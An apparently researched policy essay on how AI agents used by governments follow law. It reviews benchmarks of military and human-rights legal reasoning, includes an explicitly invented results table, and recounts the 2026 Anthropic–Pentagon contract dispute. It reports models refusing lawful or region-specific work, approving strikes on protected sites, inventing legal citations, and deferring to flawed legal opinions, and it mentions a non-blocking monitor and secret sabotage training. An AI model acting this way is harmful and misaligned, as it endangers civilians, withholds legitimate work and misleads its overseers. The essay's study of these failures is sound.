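The simplest test is to ask a model for help with a war crime. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) contains 322 such requests, based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law. These rules forbid acts such as starving civilians, using human shields and pretending to surrender. Hernandez Delgado reports that most of the eight models tested refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between May 2024 and January 2025, refused more than 98 per cent.

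The models did worse when a request used technical language or asked for code. This matters for government work because an official is more likely to ask for a script that reroutes food deliveries than for help starving a town. Mavi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which several models answered harmful questions rephrased in the past tense, such as how people made Molotov cocktails.

A refusal is more useful when the agent names the rule that a request might break, because a human reviewer can then check whether the agent is right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained 80 per cent of its refusals, while other models often gave no explanation. A short safety instruction improved the explanations of most models.

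Every request in this test was for an unlawful act, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The refusal rates therefore don't show whether a model would let a lawful attack go ahead.

### Why close cases are harder

A model can learn to refuse phrases like "bomb the hospital" without understanding distinction or proportionality, because the wording itself describes a crime. A real order would more likely contain coordinates, a time and a weapon, and the agent would have to find out that the building is a hospital. It might then learn that enemy troops are firing from the roof. A hospital can lose its protection if the troops ignore a warning to stop, but the agent would still have to weigh the harm to the patients.

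GPT-4o did very well at the easier task but badly when it had to command a country in simulated conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested it alongside Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulations set in three regions, with the models choosing actions from a catalogue over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

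The models also became more tolerant of civilian deaths as the fighting went on. Drinkall gave each strike a simulated casualty value, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test cannot detect this drift. But the three models are old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept, not as a prediction of how a specially built military system would behave.

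### Newer models as commanders

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in early 2026. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945 but omit the names of countries and places. One resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. In each scenario, the model plays a commander and drafts a plan for a situation that contains a legal difficulty, such as human shields, a heritage site or a military target next to a protected building.

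The table shows how many scenarios each model refused to answer, how often its choices complied with the law, and how many of the relevant legal limits it mentioned.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Lawful choices | Legal limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
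| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The bottom three are small models that can run on a laptop, which a unit without a reliable connection might need. They often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing them to run faster made them even worse, and Llama 3.2-3B's share of lawful choices fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. The three leading commercial models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when they had to balance several military aims. Across all nine models, disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent.

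Across the nine models, refusal rates and legal compliance rise together, with a correlation of about 0.7, because the small models refuse least and break the law most. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the two are "completely decoupled" is therefore too strong. But refusal rates are a poor guide for choosing between the leading models. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and still made fewer lawful choices when it answered.

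Li and colleagues have better evidence in the pattern of refusals. The three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any based on wars in the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. The scenarios did not name countries, so it is unclear how the models distinguished them. A military agent that refuses tasks according to region would abandon some lawful operations and help with unlawful ones elsewhere.

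The models that mentioned more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, which suggests that most violations happened because the model missed a limit. Five of the nine models could reason at length before answering, and doing so raised their share of lawful choices by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This gives some support to the idea in *Treaty-Following AI* that an agent should check in writing for legal problems before it acts.

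Errors caused by conflicting information were harder to fix. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with contradictory reports, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the other. The score measures tactical quality rather than legal compliance, but a commander who ignores a credible report of civilians in a building has not taken feasible precautions.

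### Models as judges of legality

Three military lawyers turned the legal principles in WARBENCH into checklists, which three AI models used to grade the answers. To test this method, Li and colleagues compared five models' grades with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average and judged 6.2 per cent of the lawful decisions unlawful. When the models relied on their own legal judgment instead, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent and they judged 20 per cent of the lawful decisions unlawful.

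These results may be more relevant to law-following AI than the main scores, because an agent that checks its own plan against a treaty is doing the same task as the grader, usually without a checklist. However, the sample is so small that a single scenario changes a model's agreement by almost four points. Three of the nine models in the main test also graded it, so they may have favoured their own answers.

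WARBENCH does not measure how often human officers would make the same mistakes, and it leaves out the people who would work with the model. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that tests should cover the whole system, including the data, the screen, the operators and the pace of work. The United States credits AI tools with producing roughly 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran. If a system wrongly cleared 1 per cent of those, it would wrongly clear ten a day, and the staff would have little time to find them. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the leading AI companies do not include international law or military decision support in the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to sell.

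### Human-rights law

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test on one right, the right to water. In one scenario, residents of a slum walk for hours to contaminated wells while the state spends its budget on industrial projects. The model has to identify the kind of failure, choose the rule that applies, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and suggest remedies.

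In May 2026, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a fast version of Gemini 3 scored between 51 and 58 per cent overall, and Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 34 per cent. The three leading models chose the right rule 72 to 77 per cent of the time. They identified the kind of failure 47 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the question, but ranked the rules acceptably only 18 to 24 per cent of the time.

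Some of the low scores may reflect the test more than the models. Thais and colleagues set a strict standard for the rankings and are now redesigning those questions. Human-rights experts gave the ranking questions a passing mark in only 63 per cent of their ratings, and some thought that a single scenario could involve several kinds of failure. The two people who judged the remedies agreed about which were good enough only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The results for choosing the right rule are the most trustworthy, since the experts passed those questions 91 per cent of the time. But a model that can identify which article protects the right to water may still fail to recognise that a government's budget violates it.

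*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) covers far more rights, with 1,124 questions on all thirty articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948, and it is not itself a binding treaty. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the researchers put the questions to ChatGPT 5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Fanar 2, a Qatari model. They judged 73 per cent of ChatGPT's answers consistent with the Declaration, compared with 50 per cent for Fanar, 49 per cent for Gemini and 45 per cent for Grok.

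When the models set aside a right, they usually argued that efficiency, safety or the greater good outweighed it, and seldom rejected it openly. Grok, for example, favoured seizing an indigenous burial ground to build a hospital for 50,000 people. Raad and colleagues suggest that developers are training models to weigh trade-offs in almost every field, although international law allows no trade-offs over torture or slavery.

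That is a plausible worry, but some of their marking is stricter than the law. They marked Grok and Gemini wrong for supporting the detention of a man who had made credible death threats but had not yet hurt anyone, though the European Convention on Human Rights allows detention when it is reasonably considered necessary to prevent an offence. They also marked ChatGPT wrong for saying that a state could accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments, because they considered consent irrelevant in that case. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids experiments without "free consent", so a lawyer would ask whether such a prisoner can consent freely.

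The same two people wrote the questions and marked the answers, and they designed the questions to provoke failures. The percentages therefore measure agreement with one demanding reading of the Declaration under pressure. They don't show how often a model would violate human rights in ordinary office work.

In another part of the study, Raad and colleagues took 711 answers they had judged partly in line with the Declaration and made other models label each one either "aligned" or "misaligned". Given identical instructions, GPT-4o-mini marked 62 per cent of them as misaligned and a version of Fanar marked 9 per cent. Two ministries that designated the same human-rights treaties could therefore get very different refusals if they bought different models.

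### Customary international law

Nobody seems to have scored models on customary international law, but in *Large Language Models and International Law* Deeks and Hollis questioned two at length, Meta AI and a version of ChatGPT with data up to July 2024. Both did well on settled questions, answering that custom forbids torture, does not forbid the death penalty, and does not let states claim territorial waters of fifteen nautical miles. ChatGPT also found a 2017 Nigerian law against torture and noted the gap between that law and police practice.

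The models did worse when the professors asked for evidence. ChatGPT had listed ten countries, including Kenya, Mexico and Indonesia, as supporters of a rule on when a state is responsible for armed groups and other private actors. The only source it gave was a set of African guidelines on the equality of gay and transgender people, which contained nothing about those countries' views. It also wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to 200 miles of sea, then wrote that it had no evidence for this. Meta AI invented a ruling of the International Court of Justice on the death penalty.

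When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT how it identified customary international law, it correctly described how lawyers examine what states do and why, but it had not done this itself. In another conversation, it responded that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training data and does not independently examine the evidence. An agent that works this way will probably be right where textbooks agree but unreliable where a lawyer would need to consult archives.

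The two models also gave different answers on whether the United States had persistently objected to a rule on invalid treaty reservations, so two American agents, one built on each model, might have reached different conclusions about whether that rule bound their government.

These were informal conversations with models that are now more than two years out of date. Newer agents can search for and open documents, which should prevent many of the false citations. Searching will not resolve how much practice is enough to make a custom, which lawyers also dispute.

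### Unjust and unauthorised rules

Researchers have tested models on domestic law much more than on international law. The well-known LegalBench collection has 162 tasks written by experts. Thais and colleagues report that, across such tests, models consistently recall the law better than they apply it, and that their accuracy falls sharply when a problem takes several steps of reasoning. Most of these tests pose legal questions without putting the model in an official's position.

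In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) looked at what models do when a rule may not deserve obedience. They used another AI model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair, while others were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority. About a fifth of the rules came from governments or international bodies, and the rest came from armies, landlords, schools, employers and others. In one case, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

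The tests covered 18 versions of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models failed to help in 75.4 per cent of the cases where the rule was defective or the user had a good reason to break it. Answers that offered sympathy or general information but no way to do what the user wanted counted as failures. Even when helping required no dangerous knowledge, the models declined 59.6 per cent of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. Grok 4 helped most, in 58 per cent of these cases, but it also helped people evade fair rules a third of the time.

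Pattison and colleagues regard this as a failure of moral reasoning. Some of this behaviour is correct for an AI agent that is supposed to follow domestic law, because an unjust statute remains law until a court or legislature removes it. The refusals are more worrying when the rule was never valid. When the body that made the rule had no authority to do so, the models helped only 32.9 per cent of the time. A government's AI agent that behaved the same way might enforce a regulation that the minister had no power to make.

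The study gives only weak evidence of this, because the models were advising private people, not carrying out an official's orders. A model might refuse to help a citizen dodge an unlawful regulation and also refuse to help a clerk enforce it. Researchers could test this by giving models both requests.

### The missing tests

None of these studies put two bodies of law in conflict, and none gave a model a government's legal opinion to see whether it would defer. The closest study is *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which found that four small open models became more likely to refuse harmless requests when the user claimed some kind of authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. But a claim of authority is not a legal argument, and larger models may react differently.

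A better test could use the deportation flight to a country where a man may face torture. The agent would work in a simulated ministry, with the power to book the flight, refuse, or refer the case to a superior. Researchers would run the case many times and change one thing at a time:

- The designated law could be domestic law alone, domestic law with a peremptory minimum, or domestic law with all the state's treaties.
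- The statute could permit the deportation or require it.
- The file could contain no legal opinion, a sound one, or one with a serious error, such as the narrow definition of torture that US Justice Department lawyers adopted in 2002.
- The same opinion could come from the justice ministry or from an unknown lawyer.

The test would also need matching cases in which the flight is plainly lawful, so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything. Lawyers from several countries would agree on the right answers beforehand. Researchers could borrow facts from real court cases but would have to disguise them, since models may have memorised the rulings. Li and colleagues discarded any scenario that the open models appeared to have memorised.

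The invented results below show how such a test could reveal undue deference. The law on the flight is uncertain, and the sound opinion cites a recent court ruling the agent had not found.

| Legal opinion in the file | Agent A books the flight | Agent B books the flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Sound opinion that the flight is lawful | 75% | 80% |
| Flawed opinion that the flight is lawful | 25% | 80% |

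Agent A responds to the quality of the argument. Agent B books the flight whenever a government lawyer approves it, so adding a treaty to its designated law would not protect anyone if the minister had a compliant lawyer. Without the flawed legal opinion, the two agents would look almost the same.

### Which body of law do models apply best?

The evidence does not show whether present models apply one body of law better than another. Claude Opus 4.6 made lawful choices 92 per cent of the time in WARBENCH's war scenarios, while its successor scored 51 per cent on the right to water. These scores are not directly comparable, because a WARBENCH plan counts as lawful if it breaks no rule, whereas the water test also requires a nearly correct ranking of treaties and UN comments. A fair comparison would give the same model one set of facts, ask what each body of law requires, and have lawyers mark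 all the answers to the same standard.

In the studies, models were good at refusing flagrant crimes and recalling settled rules, but worse at balancing harms and at noticing legal problems that nobody had pointed out. This slightly favours a peremptory minimum that covers only flagrant cases, because few rules are more settled than the bans on slavery and genocide. But no study has tested the peremptory norms as a group. Those norms also include the basic rules of humanitarian law, and all three models that Drinkall tested broke one of these rules by attacking civilian objects.

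For the harder tasks, the best evidence favours giving the agent more specific instructions. In WARBENCH, the lawyers' checklists raised the graders' agreement with experts by almost 18 points, far more than extra reasoning increased the commanders' lawful choices. An asylum agency could have its lawyers write similar checklists for removals, including a question about whether the receiving country might send the person on to somewhere more dangerous.

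## May a developer hold a government's AI to more than the law requires?

An asylum agency's lawyers can write a checklist for its AI agent, but the underlying model will usually come from a private company with its own rules, some of which forbid things the law allows. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two such rules for its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department tried to exclude it from military work.

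### Two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for its commercial customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

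That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine records the government buys without a warrant into a picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

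Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to March 2026. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of allowing all lawful uses. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

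Michael later told the court that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is true, it is the Pentagon's best practical complaint, because an officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a company's approval. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* includes Anthropic's reply that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

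### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

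On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

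Michael set out the official reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He argued that terms restricting the military "beyond the limitations imposed by law" gave Anthropic an operational veto, and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. On that view, any supplier that held a military AI to more than the law requires would be a supply-chain risk.

### Opposite results in two courts

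The Pentagon relied on two statutes for the designations, which Anthropic challenged in two courts on 9 March. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in California, who blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. According to Fortune (2026), she said her ruling was about how the government had responded to the policy debate over military AI, not about the debate itself.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted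 the restrictions for two years. She also cited an email from 4 March, after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here".

She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving the company no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them first. Anthropic could have rebutted the memo's warning that it could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, since undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

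Lin also rejected the memo's reading of the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation made under a 2018 supply-chain law, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. He held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported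 AI regulation. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's victory in California therefore did not remove the second designation, which still barred the military and its contractors from using Claude.

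### The question neither court answered

Lin ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that asks for more than the law requires, and neither case was about which law a government's AI must follow. MeriTalk reports that her ruling permanently blocked the designation. She did not hold that Anthropic's limits were wise or that the Pentagon had to accept them, and she wrote that it was free to choose another vendor. If the Pentagon had only let the contract lapse, it would probably have had little to defend in court.

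The appeals court's reasoning could matter more for law-following AI. According to Stanciuc, the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In Lin's more charitable account of one such incident, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

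A law-following AI would also refuse some orders, sometimes wrongly. If wrongful refusals can support a finding of supply-chain risk, a defence secretary could use them to exclude a company whose model is good at refusing illegal orders. A court might well treat the refusal of an illegal order differently from the refusal of a legal one, but often only the agency would know which kind of order the AI had refused.

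### What the other companies signed

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept the use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to Fortune (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company SpaceX, to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", DW reports.

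The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government. They include the 2025 contracts under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI built prototypes for the military, and OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 for classified networks. In September the outlet was still waiting for Google's and xAI's equivalent contracts for classified networks. OpenAI had published parts of its own agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

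| Company | Uses allowed | Laws named in the public text | Would a later change in the law matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it wanted) | All but the two exclusions | The exclusions do not depend on any law | No |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with some limits on surveillance and weapons | The Fourth Amendment, three statutes, an executive order and a Pentagon directive | OpenAI says no, but the published clauses leave room for doubt |
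| Google | "Lawful operational use" | Not public as of September 2026 | Not public as of September 2026 |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | Not public as of September 2026 | Not public as of September 2026 |

The three statutes are the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops for policing. None of OpenAI's published clauses mentions a treaty or any other source of international law. Some international law would still apply, through the treaties that count as federal law and through the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires commanders to follow the law of war. But an agent working under these clauses would be bound only by the international law that the American government thinks it has accepted, which excludes the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights when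 officials act abroad.

The clause on weapons bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a commander's decision to launch one can count as that judgment. OpenAI's technical protection is stronger. It provides its models only through the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

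OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen the limits. The published clauses are less clear. The directive carries a date, but other phrases, such as "applicable law", could easily mean the law at the time of use. This matters because the president can rewrite an executive order, and the Pentagon its own directives, without Congress's approval. If the contract freezes the law, it can only add protection, since the Pentagon would also have to obey any stricter law Congress passed later.

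On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced a further clause that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. No federal statute clearly forbids the government to buy such data, so OpenAI may have won a limit that goes beyond the law, much like the one Anthropic wanted. However, the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which wanted bans that would hold even if the government argued that the uses were legal.

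### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

A contract can forbid a use without making the model refuse it. Anthropic's exclusions were contractual, and according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

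OpenAI's approach is nearly the reverse. Its contract permits all lawful purposes, but the company says it keeps full control of the filters around its models and that its own cleared staff stay involved. Its system could therefore block a use that the contract allows.

The Pentagon wanted fewer such refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that and said the document was not final. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

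A model can refuse fewer requests and still follow the law just as closely. An analyst who studies terrorist bombings, for example, needs a model that will discuss bombs, and a commercial model may refuse. But a target for the overall refusal rate also counts correct refusals as failures. A contract could avoid this by separately measuring how often the model refuses lawful requests and how often it carries out unlawful ones.

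### Should elected officials set the limits?

Hegseth's main argument was that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Katsas similarly held that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Some critics of military AI also dislike giving companies this role. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

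The worry is easier to see with a limit that Anthropic's supporters would dislike. Suppose Congress votes to help defend Taiwan, and the company whose model plans the supply flights does a lot of business in China. If the company's terms barred using the model for operations near Taiwan, it would be protecting its shareholders' interests by restricting a policy that elected representatives had chosen.

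The best reply is that something can be lawful without elected representatives having approved it. Congress has not forbidden the military to map every citizen's contacts with purchased data, but it never voted to allow this either. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers also decide what is lawful until a court disagrees, and secret programmes may never reach a court. The Justice Department's 2002 memo on torture shows how far government lawyers can stretch a definition. So a developer's limit may restrain officials without contradicting anything the legislature has decided.

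This reply works well for surveillance of citizens, where the people at risk are also the voters who are supposed to control the government. It would not justify the Taiwan exclusion. It also doesn't make the company accountable, whereas an official at least answers to an elected president.

### Does a gap in the law justify a company's limit?

Amodei's argument that the law lags is plausible, because legislators wrote the rules on buying data before a machine could read all of it. But people who accept this may still disagree about what the new rules should be, and Congress has not settled whether such purchases need a warrant. A company that imposes its own rule takes a side in an unresolved political dispute. If it can do this for privacy, another company can do it for gun control or immigration.

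In the company's defence, its rule covers only its own product. Congress can still pass a law either way, and the Pentagon can buy a different model. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon had the right to choose contractors that suited it better. Lin wrote in March that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude".

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He has a point, because selling a product with conditions is different from declining to sell it. By 2026 Claude was embedded in classified systems, and even Hegseth allowed six months to remove it. A condition that seemed harmless when the contract was signed could hinder the military during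 a war, when switching suppliers is hardest.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the government can turn to another developer. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline, so Anthropic had no veto in practice. That would have been different if every leading developer had kept the same exclusions. Fortune reported that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI urged something close to this in an open letter supporting Anthropic. A shared refusal would protect citizens better, but it would also give a few companies real power over military policy. Congress would then have a good reason to settle the question by statute.

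Anthropic's case is stronger on autonomous weapons, where it relied on its knowledge of the product. A manufacturer can state the maximum load of its crane without claiming a veto over construction policy. The Pentagon can run its own tests and may disagree with Anthropic. But humanitarian law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and a commander who used a model against its maker's warning would struggle to show that she had done so. The developer's extra limit could therefore help the government obey the law.

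A developer can therefore reasonably hold a government's AI to more than the law requires if it announces the limits before the sale and defines them clearly enough for officers to plan around. Anthropic announced its two exclusions. Approving exceptions by phone, if Anthropic did propose this, would have been a mistake, because it would have given the company a say in individual operations. Secretly training a model to fail at lawful tasks would be worse, and close to the sabotage the supply-chain statutes are meant to prevent.

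### The developers' published rules

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and replaced it with a new version in January 2026. The constitution asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gain it by a fair process, whether courts and elections can check it, and whether those who hold it act openly. The constitution adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them.

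OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on law. Its late-2025 version bars models from taking illegal actions and from helping with a short list of grave harms, including genocide, war crimes, torture and mass surveillance. This resembles the peremptory-minimum rule plus a ban on mass surveillance.

Claude's constitution and the Model Spec could lead to different results if a legislature passed a statute cancelling the next election. The constitution gives a model grounds to refuse to help carry it out. A model following the Model Spec's rule on illegal actions would first have to decide whether the statute was valid, though other parts of the Model Spec also oppose undermining people's participation in civic life.

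It is less clear how far either document governs the versions that officials use. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, but this does not show that Anthropic trained it to refuse the same abuses of power. OpenAI says that its list of grave harms applies to all its deployments and that it gives the Pentagon no models without safety training. However, its February contract has a heading for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", and the government blacked out all the text beneath it before releasing the contract to The Intercept.

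## Which public body should choose and interpret the law?

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated limits with the Pentagon partly because Congress had not set any. If governments are to use law-following AI, a public body has to choose the designated law, and someone has to decide what that law means in unclear cases. The same body could do both, but doesn't have to. Kolt and colleagues treat which areas of law an AI follows and how it interprets them as separate design decisions. They also ask who should determine which country's law applies, and list legislators, courts, developers and users as the possibilities.

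The power to interpret the law can matter more than the power to choose it. If a legislature chooses international humanitarian law but the president decides whether there is a war, the president largely decides whom the AI agents may help to kill.

### Setting the standard through procurement

A legislature can set a standard for government AI by controlling what agencies buy and use, without regulating the whole industry. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before an agency may deploy them in sensitive jobs. Congress could also require agencies to use chips that run only certified agents. But whoever wrote the test would have to interpret the law, and that interpretation would shape every agent that passed.

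Governments already use purchasing rules to influence models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, though the order allows exceptions for national-security systems. But he or a later president can revoke the order without Congress, whereas repealing a statute takes a public vote in Congress.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee came close to choosing a designated law for military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the systems it covers to comply with international law, applicable treaties, the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. This list includes more international law than OpenAI's published contract clauses mention. Another bill on autonomous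 weapons, published on GovInfo, adds all applicable American law to a similar list.

The committee's list has no order of priority, and one item on it is the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Five days before the committee finished, Trump had ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons. Liang describes other requirements, including human supervision, a way to stop the system and records of how it selected targets, but none that would require the system to refuse unlawful orders.

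The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in the US Senate, would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis, wherever the data came from. This would cover purchased location data, which no federal statute clearly protects. The bill restricts the Pentagon's use of AI but does not require the AI to refuse anything. The defence secretary could waive its limits on autonomous weapons only after certifying that a system departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained human operators make mistakes. Refusing an illegal order would be a departure from the commander's intent, so this provision would count against a weapon that follows the law.

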